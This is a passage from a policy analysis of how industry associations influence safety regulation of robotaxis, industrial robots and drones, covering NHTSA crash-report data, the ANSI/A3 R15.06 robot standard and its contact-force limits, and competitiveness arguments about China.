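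Still, the associations use the same data when they can combine it with mileage. AVIA's best evidence is a 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They divided the crashes Waymo reported under the order by its mileage, then compared the rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records adjusted for unreported crashes. Farrah told Congress that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

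The study is much better evidence than a raw count. The requirement to report mere allegations probably works against Waymo, since human crashes enter the comparison mainly through the police. But serious injuries are rare, so the 85% rests on few crashes. Nor does the study settle anything about deaths, because American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles:

56.7 million miles × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.7 deaths expected

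A company could therefore have no deaths over that distance and still be no safer than an average driver. An earlier analysis by the insurer Swiss Re counted insurance claims instead of crashes reported under the order. It found no injury claims against Waymo, but over only 3.8 million miles. Both results are about one company, so a regulator can learn little from them about a competitor with different software.

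Mileage reports would make the data far more useful, and several commenters asked for them in 2026. NHTSA declined because of the extra burden. The Alliance had complained that the data lacked mileage, but its list of changes did not include collecting it.

Confidentiality is the other obstacle. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash, which are the details most likely to explain why it happened. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions limit what the public can learn even about deaths. NHTSA says it cannot share the withheld information with state governments either. The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from requiring their own reports on the same crashes, as the Alliance asked in May. A state could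 then have to decide whether to let a robotaxi company keep operating on its roads without knowing which software version a crashed car was running.

### Rules on how the vehicles behave

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would write performance standards for automated driving systems. In July its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). He said emergency crews don't bring extra people to move stranded robotaxis. Claims Journal also linked the planned standards to Waymo's failures around school buses and construction zones.

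Those incidents seem to have shaped what the standards will cover, but AVIA's 2025 proposal had already included a test of whether a vehicle detects and responds to active emergency vehicles. The failures made AVIA's request more urgent for NHTSA and gave companies with good results a reason to want competitors tested.

The agency has moved faster on removing requirements, the easier half of what the industry wanted. Between March and June 2026 it published four proposals to adapt or lift existing standards for vehicles without manual controls, covering gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, tyre labels and brakes. By the end of July it had not proposed any text for the behaviour standards. The gap doesn't prove a lack of interest, because writing a test for how software should respond to a fire engine is harder than deleting a rule about wipers.

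### How long the effects lasted

Crashes have delayed bills, but they can't explain why Congress has passed none in eight years, because preemption, arbitration and jobs divided members before the Tempe crash and still did in 2026. Crashes also didn't prevent votes in the industry's favor. A House subcommittee narrowly approved the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, after Waymo's trouble with school buses had become public.

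Crashes and crash reports probably changed what the industry offers. AVIA now proposes behaviour tests, a safety case and a public crash database, which is more than the 2017 House bill would have required. The Tempe and Cruise crashes are likely reasons, although a company with a good safety record and a large staff also has less to fear from such rules than a newcomer.

The reporting order has lasted longest and had the most effect. From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on the reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But a later administration could withdraw the order without the public process that repealing a regulation requires. NHTSA is drafting a regulation to replace it. The Alliance had asked for a proper rulemaking, but it may not like the result. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* quotes the agency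 as considering a wider range of reportable incidents and compulsory reports of fleet size and mileage.

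## How an industry association writes the robot safety standard

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has no rule specific to robots. OSHA's *Robotics* instead refers employers to voluntary standards as guidance. The main American one is R15.06, which the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) publishes.

A3 also advocates for the robot industry and campaigns for a national robotics strategy. When it announced the latest edition of R15.06, A3 (2025) described itself as "the leading global advocate for the benefits of automating", with members from more than 1,400 organisations. The drone and car associations had to persuade officials to use their wording, but A3 manages the committee that writes the robot standard. A3 sells the standard for $655 to members and $769 to everyone else, according to its *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025).

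### How a draft becomes a standard

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, does not write standards itself. It accredits organisations that do, including A3, and each acts as the secretariat, or administrator, for its own committees. Under the procedures in ANSI (2025), a standard such as R15.06 goes through these steps:

1. The secretariat announces the project. Anyone with a "direct and material interest" may take part, and the secretariat cannot require voters to join the association.
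2. A subcommittee writes a draft, and the public can comment on it.
3. An approval committee votes. In the voting rule that ANSI gives as an example, most members must vote, and at least two-thirds of those who vote yes or no must approve.
4. The secretariat must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. It sends unresolved objections to the voters, who can change their votes, and to ANSI.
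5. ANSI checks that the secretariat followed the procedure. Objectors can appeal on procedural grounds, first to the secretariat itself and then to ANSI.

On paper, ANSI's rules give dissenters more protection than they have on the FAA's drone committees. The chairs of the BVLOS committee refused to mark disputed recommendations in their report. Under ANSI's rules, they would have had to put each unresolved objection before the voters.

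ANSI also requires a balance of interests. The secretariat sorts voters into categories, normally producers, users and people with a general interest. For a safety standard, the traditional test is that no category has more than a third of the members. A category with a full third of the members cannot block a standard alone, but it can if one other member abstains. For example, if a committee has 33 members and all 11 producers vote no, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds when everyone else votes yes, and fails if one of the others abstains.

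In robotics, the "users" are mostly companies that buy robots. Unions can count as users or have their own category, but the rules do not reserve a seat for them, so a committee could pass the balance test without a worker representative. Nobody has to check whether one interest dominates unless someone complains in writing. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply it very differently.

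### Who had a vote

The Robotic Industries Association, A3's predecessor, published the 1999 edition of R15.06. That edition, *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999), lists the full committee that approved it, with 33 voting organisations and subcommittees. It does not give their interest categories, so the table groups them by main business.

| Type of member | Seats | Examples |
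|---|---|---|
| Companies that used robots | 10 | Ford, Caterpillar, Corning |
| Companies that sold robots, sensors or software | 9 | ABB, Adept, SICK |
| The association's own subcommittees | 4 | Safety, performance |
| Universities and government laboratories | 4 | Lehigh University, Sandia |
| Other trade associations | 3 | Plastics, electrical equipment |
| Insurers and testing laboratories | 2 | Liberty Mutual, Underwriters Laboratories |
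| Unions | 1 | United Auto Workers (UAW) |

The UAW's representative, James Howe, also sat on the subcommittee that drafted the text, so the union had a say in the wording, but it had only one of the 33 votes. No organisation of injured workers appears on the list. Liberty Mutual, which insured employers against the cost of workplace injuries, probably had the strongest financial reason to want fewer of them.

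Robot makers had slightly fewer seats on this committee than their customers and did not control it. Both groups want robots to stay affordable, but customers also want makers to be responsible for as much of the safety work as possible. The association recorded who voted but not how they voted, whereas the FAA published the BVLOS committee's ballots.

For the 2025 edition, Todd Dickey, a safety consultant at Honda, chaired the drafting subcommittee, and Bill Edwards of the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman was vice chair. Van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* describes the members as integrators (the firms that install robots), suppliers, researchers, users and producers, many of them affiliated with A3, and does not mention unions. ANSI requires A3 to give the names and categories of the voters to anyone with an interest in the standard who asks.

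Taking part also requires time and money. In *From The Desk of Our Safety Director* (Franklin), the association told companies that their voting members needed an employer's support to travel to meetings. In spring 2016 the subcommittee met for a full day in Detroit, while a related group chose delegates for a meeting in Sweden. A robot maker can treat such trips as part of an engineer's job, but a union has to pay for them out of its members' dues.

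### From an American standard to an international one and back

The association began work on R15.06 in the early 1980s and published the first edition in 1986. After the 1999 edition, it turned to ISO 10218, the international standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A3's *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* states that ISO used the 1999 American edition to update its text: "We essentially 'globalized' the safety of industrial robots". The United States sent a delegation to all 25 meetings of the ISO working group up to that point. ISO published the part for robot makers in 2006 and the part for integrators in 2011, and the association then adopted both as R15.06-2012.

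The 2025 edition was written the same way. A3's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025) says that its subcommittee gave the ISO group "personnel and substantive input", and that the American standard reproduces the two ISO parts in full. Roberta Nelson Shea is the closest link between the two bodies. She chaired the American committee for 23 years and then led the ISO working group while employed by Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people (Machine Design, *Roberta Nelson Shea*). She told the trade magazine Control Design that she had pushed for harmonization "to reduce the costs and burdens to the entire robotic supply chain".

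The evidence that the association influenced the rules is stronger here than for most of the drone and car rules, because its text came first, its people helped write the next version, and nobody disputes either fact. Still, ISO's members vote by country, and about 30 people from many countries worked on the 2025 revision. In OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, A3's president credited the association with a "pivotal role", but he was addressing his own industry.

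Harmonization reduced the standard's protections for workers. The 1999 edition gave duties to manufacturers, integrators, installers and the employer who used the robot. ISO's standards do not cover users, so when the association adopted them in 2012, the employer's duties disappeared. The Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019) acknowledged that the standard had nothing for the employer, who has to keep the robot safe once it is running. It offered guidance, but a technical report cannot set requirements. The association restored the employer's duties in October 2025 with a new Part 3, which American committees wrote separately, according to ISHN's *Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard Now Available for Purchase*.

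### What changed in 2025

The new texts are much longer:

| Document | Previous edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, for robot makers | 50 pages | 95 pages |
| ISO 10218-2, for integrators | 72 pages | 223 pages |
| R15.06, Parts 1 and 2 | 162 pages | 374 pages |

The page counts, which come from ANSI, exaggerate how much the requirements grew, because ISO merged in several documents that it used to publish separately, including its specification for robots that work beside people. Maren Roush, who manages A3's robotics standards, said that the revision mostly clarified existing requirements, but also that it contains more than 30 safety functions, up from two or three in the 2012 edition (Mehta, 2025, *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*). A safety function is a control that keeps the robot within a limit, for example by stopping it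 if it moves too fast.

The cybersecurity requirements are new. They belong in a safety standard because many limits on a modern robot are software settings, so an intruder who raised the speed limit would make the robot more dangerous.

The committees also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", or "cobot". The association had coined "collaborative robot" in 2003 with large six-jointed arms in mind, according to its former standards director in an article by the gripper maker Robotiq. Manufacturers later sold small, light arms under that name, and buyers could easily conclude that the arm itself was safe. The 2025 text instead refers to a "collaborative application", which is sensible engineering because a gentle arm holding a knife is still dangerous. The change also shifts attention from the arm's maker to the integrator and the employer, who decide what the arm does.

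### How fast a robot may touch a person

In some collaborative applications, a moving robot may touch a worker if the contact is gentle enough. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), known as ISO/TS 15066, distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body part against something. The specification limits force and pressure for each part of the body, and an integrator can convert the force limit into a maximum speed.

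The method treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. When the robot hits it, the energy of the collision compresses the spring until the force reaches *F*. If the spring absorbs all the energy, then:

½μv² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the body part (m<sub>H</sub>) with that of the robot (m<sub>R</sub>):

μ = 1 / (1/m<sub>H</sub> + 1/m<sub>R</sub>)

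The specification calculates m<sub>R</sub> by adding the load the robot carries to half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load has an m<sub>R</sub> of 13 kilograms. The table uses the specification's figures for the human body.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, transient contact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness *k* | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
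| Mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 0.57 kg | 9.8 kg |
| Maximum speed | 1.35 m/s | 0.57 m/s |

The robot must move more slowly near the chest than near the hand, even though the chest is softer. The torso absorbs more of the energy because it isn't knocked aside as a light hand is. If the robot could hit either, the integrator has to use the lower speed.

The pressure limit can reduce the speed further. For the breastbone it is 240 newtons per square centimetre in transient contact, so a corner with an area of half a square centimetre would reach the limit at 120 newtons, and the maximum speed would fall to about 0.24 metres per second. This is one reason the shape of the tool matters as much as the choice of arm.

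The pressure limits come from an experiment that researchers at the University of Mainz ran for Germany's statutory accident insurers. They pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each volunteer said it had started to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the readings. Taken literally, three-quarters of the readings were below the limit, so many of the volunteers would have been in some pain at that pressure. OSHA says in its technical manual that the limits are meant to avoid pain. That description seems too generous, although the onset of pain is well short of injury.

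Employers' and workers' representatives jointly govern the German insurers, so workers' organisations may have influenced these values more through the insurers than through the one union seat on the American committee. ISO expected the values to change in later editions, partly because working beside robots was still new.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it let the agency turn existing consensus standards into law quickly, as ISHN's *Managing Best Practices* (2010) explains. That power expired after two years. The first robot standard, R15.06, came out 13 years later, so it never became a regulation.

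OSHA can still use the standard as evidence. To penalise an employer, the agency needs a rule that applies, a violation, a hazard and workers exposed to it, according to another Control Design article. Where no specific rule applies, it can use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. A consensus standard helps prove that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to control it.

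OSHA's manual describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of an optical sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker. In a case like this, an inspector could cite OSHA's general rules on guarding machines and cutting off their power, and use R15.06 to show what adequate protection looks like.

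OSHA (1987) told the agency's staff that they could consult the first edition. The relationship became formal with an agreement, published as OSHA's *A3* (2015) but signed in October 2017, in which the association promised to help train the agency's staff and support its work on the technical manual. The resulting chapter relies throughout on R15.06 and the association's technical reports, and reproduces some of the association's diagrams. The manual is not a rule, but OSHA may base a citation on it, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

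OSHA came to use the association's text as its reference without proposing a rule or taking public comments. It might have chosen the same text anyway, because there was no other American standard of similar scope. The agency's reference can also become outdated, and its robotics page still lists the 2012 edition.

Contracts and foreign law give the standard more force. OSHA advises employers to require compliance with R15.06 in their contracts with integrators, and such a clause makes the standard binding between the two companies. *ISO 10218 Revisions* (Nelson Shea, 2022) notes that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 was a harmonised standard under European machinery law. A maker who followed it could therefore presume that its robots met the corresponding legal requirements. Companies prefer to sell one model everywhere, so American workers probably get some protection from European law.

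### Whether the standard is stricter or quicker than a regulation

Roush told Mehta that industrial robots have a much better safety record than other machinery, and credited rigorous standards. Using federal records, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. But the count alone is not enough to tell what caused the good record. Employers have traditionally kept robots behind fences, so few people came near a moving one. A fair comparison with other machines would need the hours that people spent close to each. Collaborative applications remove the fences, so the older record is a poor guide to their safety.

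Robot accidents often happen outside normal production. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many occurred during programming, testing, repair or adjustment, when a worker is inside the fence. Employers organise these tasks, but from 2012 to 2025 the American standard had no requirements for them.

The standard has sometimes been strict. In 1999 the committee required owners to add safeguards to some robots already in use, a step regulators often avoid because of the cost. But the standard is voluntary, and the association does not judge whether anyone complies. The foreword to the 1999 edition placed the "ultimate responsibility" for protecting people around robots on those people themselves.

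Industry also argues that committees move faster than agencies. The association did start sooner, with a standard in 1986, while OSHA still has none. But its revisions have been slow. Fryman (2012), in *New 2012 Edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06 About to be Approved*, wrote that the 2012 edition had taken more than ten years, and Roush put the next one at seven. By comparison, the Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard. Revisions are slow partly because ISO has to get many countries to agree. ISO opened voting on a draft of the integrators' part in December 2020 (ISO, 2020), and the final version appeared more than four years later.

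### Humanoid robots

A factory arm is bolted down, so the basic way to make it safe is to stop it. This does not work for a two-legged robot, which has to keep moving to stay upright and may fall on someone if its power fails. Limits on arm force do not cover that hazard.

ISO is working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively, including humanoids. In March 2026 the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) announced that two of its employees had joined the A3 committee that represents the United States in ISO's robotics work. One was helping with the early stages of the new standard. ISO is also extending an older standard for personal care robots to other service robots.

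A3 runs the American side of this work and hosts an annual forum for the humanoid industry. Companies are therefore helping to define the safety requirements before there is much accident data, as the FAA's task force did when it chose the 250-gram threshold for drones. Until the industry finishes the standard, OSHA has to rely on the general duty clause, and it will find it harder to prove that a hazard is recognised without a standard that describes it.

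### Standards for drones and cars

The standards that industries have written for drones and self-driving vehicles have gained legal force in quite different ways.

ASTM International's F3411 specifies how a drone transmits its identity. The FAA's Remote ID rule set out what the broadcast must achieve and let outside bodies propose technical methods. In 2022, after a review, the FAA accepted an ASTM method that builds on F3411 and made some additions to it. Companies could not rely on the method until the FAA had done this. The robot standard R15.06 has never gone through such a review.

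SAE International's J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. It contains no safety requirements, but it may have had the widest legal effect of these texts, because states copied its definitions into their laws and NHTSA uses its levels to decide which crashes companies must report.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a self-driving vehicle. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting, and a panel of companies, academics and other interested parties voted on the standard. It lists what a safety case must address but does not set a maximum crash rate, and no federal law requires companies to use it. It also calls for an independent assessment, which the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would not require.

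## What the argument about competition with China does to safety rules

Trade associations often defend a regulatory request by arguing that the country will otherwise lose jobs, technical leadership or strategic position, usually to China. This argument is called competitiveness framing. The drone, car and robot associations have all used it, whether to speed up federal rules, override state laws or keep Chinese products off the market. Its effect on safety depends mostly on which of these they wanted.

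### A forecast of 100,000 jobs

AUVSI's early version of the argument was about jobs. Its 2013 report, *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States*, forecast that letting drones into the national airspace would add $82.1 billion to the economy between 2015 and 2025 and create 103,776 jobs by 2025. It put the cost of each year's delay at more than $10 billion. That is a third more than the forecast's own average of about $7.5 billion a year, and it treats postponed sales as lost.

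An airline analyst and an economist wrote the report. They interviewed 30 industry experts by telephone and looked at Japan, where farmers had used unmanned aircraft for about two decades. The interviews suggested that American farmers would buy 150,000 drones a year by 2020, and Japan's ratio of drones to farmland suggested 165,000. The report used 100,000 to be cautious, and assumed that farming and public safety made up about 90% of the market. It then divided the projected jobs among the states according to how many aerospace workers each already had. This gave California 18,161 jobs and North Dakota, a farming state, 105. Within weeks, *Inside the drone economy* (Dillow, 2013) questioned whether "detailing" was the right word for this breakdown.

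The table compares the forecast with later figures from the FAA. The later figures for jobs come instead from a May 2026 speech by AUVSI's president, Michael Robbins, as reported in Autonomy Global's *AUVSI's Michael Robbins Opens XPONENTIAL 2026 With a Clear-Eyed Call* (2026).

| | Forecast, 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Integration in 2015 | Small-drone rule in 2016, BVLOS rule still unfinished in early December 2026 |
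| Largest market | 100,000 farm drones a year | 592 new registrations of large spraying drones in 2025 |
| Parts | All available from US suppliers | Most US makers depend on Chinese parts, such as batteries and motors |
| Manufacturing jobs | 34,000 in the first three years | An estimated 20,000 from factories that companies have announced since the start of 2025 |

The spraying figure leaves out the small drones that farmers use to inspect crops, and the 20,000 jobs cover the whole autonomy industry, not just drones.

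Americans bought drones in large numbers, and commercial and other non-hobby operators have registered more than a million since 2016. But most were imports. The average imported drone was worth between $1,000 and $2,000 from 2022 to 2024, while AUVSI had expected a police drone to cost about as much as a police car. So the forecast was badly wrong about manufacturing. It may have been too low for other kinds of work, because it left out training and maintenance. The FAA had issued 493,396 remote pilot certificates by the end of 2025. However, certificates are not jobs, and more than a quarter of the certified operators the FAA surveyed flew only for fun. In AUVSI's defense, the forecast's main condition was integration in 2015, which the FAA did not achieve.

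AUVSI kept using the figures after that condition had failed. Wynne quoted both totals to a House subcommittee less than three weeks before the integration deadline (*Prepared Statement of Brian Wynne*, 2015). He asked for faster rules, and he asked Congress to confirm federal preemption because California was about to restrict low flights over private property. "The longer we take, the more our nation risks losing its innovation edge," he said. He did not mention China. The following February, he repeated the totals in support of an FAA bill and said they could go higher (Sensors and Systems, *AUVSI Applauds FAA Reauthorization Bill for Advancing UAS Integration*, 2016).

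At that time the threat was that American companies would leave for countries with faster regulators. In December 2014 Amazon warned the FAA that it would move more of its drone research abroad unless it could test outdoors in the United States. By March 2015, when the FAA gave it permission to do so, Amazon was already testing in Canada. The threat may have hurried the FAA, but it did not loosen the conditions, which required Amazon to fly only in daylight, below 400 feet and within sight, with a licensed pilot at the controls.

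By 2025 trade associations were presenting China as the rival. In March the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, AVIA and other groups wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that without federal action "we will cede our leadership in this economically crucial sector to China". Shepardson's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* reports that the groups wanted NHTSA to be the sole regulator of the vehicles' hardware, software and operation, and driverless trucks to be allowed to run without a human aboard. These requests had little to do with China, and the industry had made similar ones to the Biden administration in 2023.

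### Deadlines in the name of drone dominance

President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 6 June 2025, gave the FAA 30 days to propose a rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and 240 days to issue the final one, "as appropriate". The order aims to reduce "reliance on foreign sources" and to protect the drone supply chain from foreign control, though it does not name China.

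The order probably did little to bring about the proposal, because the FAA had already sent its draft to OIRA, according to the law firm Wiley's *New Drone Executive Orders Seek to Bolster US Innovation and Airspace Security*. The FAA published the proposal a month late and missed the 1 February 2026 date for the final rule by more than ten months. Nobody could sue over the delays, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights. The drone associations may have gained more from OIRA's quick review of the draft than from the deadlines, though it is hard to know how long the review would otherwise have taken.

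The harm to safety was mostly that people had less time to argue about the rule. The FAA cited the order when it refused to give pilots and balloonists longer to comment. But it later reopened the comment period on right of way, the most disputed safety question, even though, as Daleo pointed out, this could push the final rule past the White House's deadline.

The order left the rule's safety requirements to the FAA. It also required the agency to set safety metrics for BVLOS flights within 30 days and to use its test ranges to collect safety data. The FAA also had to start using AI tools to speed up its waiver reviews, which could help or harm safety depending on how well the tools judge a flight's risk.

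The leadership argument can also support stricter rules. *Beyond Line of Sight*, by Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should lead in autonomous aviation, and that the FAA should therefore require more drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA's proposal would require this mainly where many people live. Pearl and Badgi object that population density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit, but is a poor guide to how likely the drone is to meet a crop duster. They think companies will not be able to operate at scale unless the public is confident in their safety. An association whose members would have to pay for the equipment has less reason to make this version of the argument.

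### China as a reason to override the states

The associations for self-driving vehicles use competition with China mainly to argue for a single federal rule. Farrah told the Senate in February 2026 that the United States was "presently the global AV leader", but that the lack of a federal framework left its companies fighting "with one hand tied behind their backs". He said Congress could fill this gap, and that keeping it would support China's ambitions and leave the states to lead on regulation.

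Three weeks earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) had supported the same bill but described the race differently. The Chamber wrote that China led in miles driven, rides, truckloads and vehicles in operation, and also that the bill would help the United States retain its global leadership. The day before, the Chamber had signed a joint letter, published by the consumer electronics association CTA (2026), which said the bill would help the country "remain the global leader".

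The associations can therefore argue for a federal law whether American companies are ahead or behind, either to protect their lead or to catch up. Because the argument supports the same law in both cases, it gives Congress little help in deciding whether to displace state law.

Farrah's testimony also weakens the link between state laws and the race with China. He acknowledged that American companies made their progress without a federal framework, which means under the state laws that the Chamber calls a "patchwork". He described Chinese support for the industry as running from the national government down to the cities, and more than 50 Chinese cities are testing the vehicles. Companies in China therefore deal with many local authorities too. Unlike American companies, they have public money and officials who want them to succeed.

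Chinese companies are also unlikely to take the American market. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned Chinese and Russian driving software from new passenger cars, starting with model year 2027, and some communications hardware from the two countries, starting in 2030. It said it was concerned that a hostile government could collect data from the cars or interfere with them remotely. The carmakers' Alliance had asked for more time to change suppliers. The ban strengthened the rules, because companies must now declare to the department that their cars comply. It also leaves American and Chinese robotaxi companies competing mostly in other countries, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where American state law does not apply. A federal rule could still help American companies there indirectly, since companies that grow faster at home have more money and data to use abroad.

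The associations did not cite competition with China as a reason for Congress to drop safety duties. In their joint letter, they praised the bill's safety rulemakings and cybersecurity requirements before mentioning China. But it would be wrong to credit the rivalry for those clauses, because the House had already included a cybersecurity plan in its 2017 bill. The main risk to safety was preemption without independent review of safety cases, and the China argument was a reason to accept that risk.

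So far, the argument about competition with China has not persuaded enough members. The subcommittee's Democrats worried about state powers and missing data, and it addresses neither concern.

### Keeping Chinese drones out

In September 2023 AUVSI launched the Partnership for Drone Competitiveness. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Launches Partnership for Drone Competitiveness*, it brought together American and allied makers of drones and components, along with companies that use drones, to "level the playing field" against subsidised foreign competitors. A photo in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Industry, Government Officials Tout Partnership to Promote Domestic Drone Market* shows executives from the American drone makers Skydio, BRINC and Red Cat with members of Congress at an event that November. In 2014, by contrast, DJI had helped found a coalition that promoted "U.S. competitiveness".

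AUVSI's position on bans is disputed. Robbins (2024) told a House subcommittee that AUVSI was "firmly in the middle" between people who wanted no change and people who wanted an immediate ban. He said it had "resolutely opposed" Florida's sudden ban on Chinese drones in public agencies. DroneXL, a drone news site, says it found documents showing that AUVSI privately supported an immediate ban in Utah. It says AUVSI did the same in Florida but cites no documents for that claim. It also reports that the Law Enforcement Drone Association accused AUVSI of "overt gaslighting". DroneXL has been hostile to AUVSI for years and earns commissions on products its readers buy, so its account should be read with some caution. But the dispute is about specific bills, so records of the lobbying could show who is right.

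Police forces resisted because they depend on the equipment. At the same hearing, NYPD (2024) described using drones to check bridges and buildings after an earthquake, and to watch for overcrowding in Times Square on New Year's Eve. A department that has to ground its drones before it can afford replacements temporarily loses these abilities, which also reduces safety. AUVSI replies that agencies kept buying Chinese drones despite federal security warnings.

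AUVSI also has its own stake in the restrictions. In February 2023 it launched Green UAS, which certifies drones' cybersecurity and compliance with federal supply-chain rules, and it has worked with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI and DIU Announce MOU to Improve Drone Cybersecurity*. Such a certificate is worth more to a manufacturer when customers must avoid Chinese products. The certification probably also makes drones more secure.

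The government's restrictions have come in several steps:

- Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in 2019, four years before AUVSI's partnership existed.
- In December 2023 it extended the ban to other federal agencies.
- The June 2025 order told all agencies to favour American drones, as far as the law permits.
- In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving the radios of new foreign-made drone models, which they need before anyone can sell them in the United States. Models it had already approved stayed legal.

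The FCC's action covered products from allied countries as well as Chinese ones. Congress had given security agencies a year to examine DJI's products first, and DJI complained that no agency had started. AUVSI's partnership cannot have caused the early restrictions, and the Pentagon had its own concerns. The partnership could plausibly have influenced the later restrictions, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

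The proposed BVLOS rule puts a similar restriction in a safety regulation. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that the FAA would accept only drones made in the United States or in a country that has an airworthiness agreement with it. No such agreement covers drones yet. Manufacturers and many public safety agencies warned the FAA that this would exclude most drones now in use, and Pearl and Badgi report that critics call it a backdoor ban on DLI. The clause has a safety reason, since the FAA relies on foreign regulators to inspect foreign aircraft factories. But it would exclude Chinese and French drones alike, regardless of their quality. Until an agreement covers drones, it would also reduce the choice of drones with a long flying record.

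Imports had already collapsed. According to the FAA, imports of drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds fell from about 155,000 in 2024 to 42,000 in 2025, and imports of lighter drones fell from 310,000 to 9,500. The FAA thinks higher prices drove hobbyists away. Most of the fall was in shipments from Malaysia. American businesses still registered about 10,500 drones a month in 2025, so they must have bought them from existing stocks or from sources not covered by customs data.

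The campaign to exclude Chinese drones strengthened rules on data security and supply chains. Apart from the country-of-origin clause, it barely changed the FAA's rules on how drones fly. The added security left users with higher prices and less choice, and AUVSI's American members gained customers.

### The same method for robots

On 3 February 2026 AUVSI launched the Partnership for Robotics Competitiveness on Capitol Hill. Drones' *AUVSI Launches Bipartisan Partnership for Robotics Competitiveness on Capitol Hill* says the partnership aims to secure American leadership in robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. The partnership's supporters included Boston Dynamics, Apptronik, Teradyne and several companies with military customers, such as Ghost Robotics and Forterra. Robbins warned that China was again using state money and a flood of cheap products, the method that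 had won it the drone market.

Some of the same people were also involved. Senator Ted Budd backed both partnerships. Brendan Schulman, who handled policy for DJI until 2021, now does the same job for Boston Dynamics and spoke for the new campaign. Boston Dynamics' parent company, Hyundai, is South Korean, so the "American leadership" Boston Dynamics supports depends on where the engineers work rather than who owns the company.

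On the same day, Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act with members of both parties. The bill would create a commission of 18 experts to study competitiveness, supply chains, the workforce and national security, and to report within two years. Congressional leaders and the president would choose its members. DroneXL called the bill reasonable but expressed concern about whose interests they would represent. It also predicted that state bills against Chinese components would follow within a year.

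A3 had begun its own campaign in March 2025. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *A3 Releases Vision for a U.S. National Robotics Strategy* (2025), A3 first asked for a central government robotics office and a commission of industry and academic experts. Burnstein (2026), A3's president, told a House committee that no federal office regularly dealt with the industry. A3 has less reason than AUVSI to exclude foreign rivals, because much of the industry it represents is foreign. Swiss and Japanese companies make many of the robots in American factories, and people from those companies have sat on the committees for A3's safety standard.

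Neither campaign has changed a safety rule, and there was little to change because OSHA has no rule specific to robots. AUVSI's white paper asks for standards for physical AI, so the partnership could affect safety by influencing who writes them. The partnership could also lead to cybersecurity rules like those for drones. By July 2026, Robbins had testified on robotics to three House committees in a single year, and one hearing was about the security risks of Chinese robots (Robbins, 2026).

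### Whether China leads, and whether its rules are looser

According to the FAA, China has roughly 90% of the global commercial drone market, and most American drone manufacturers still need Chinese batteries, motors, flight controllers or circuit boards.

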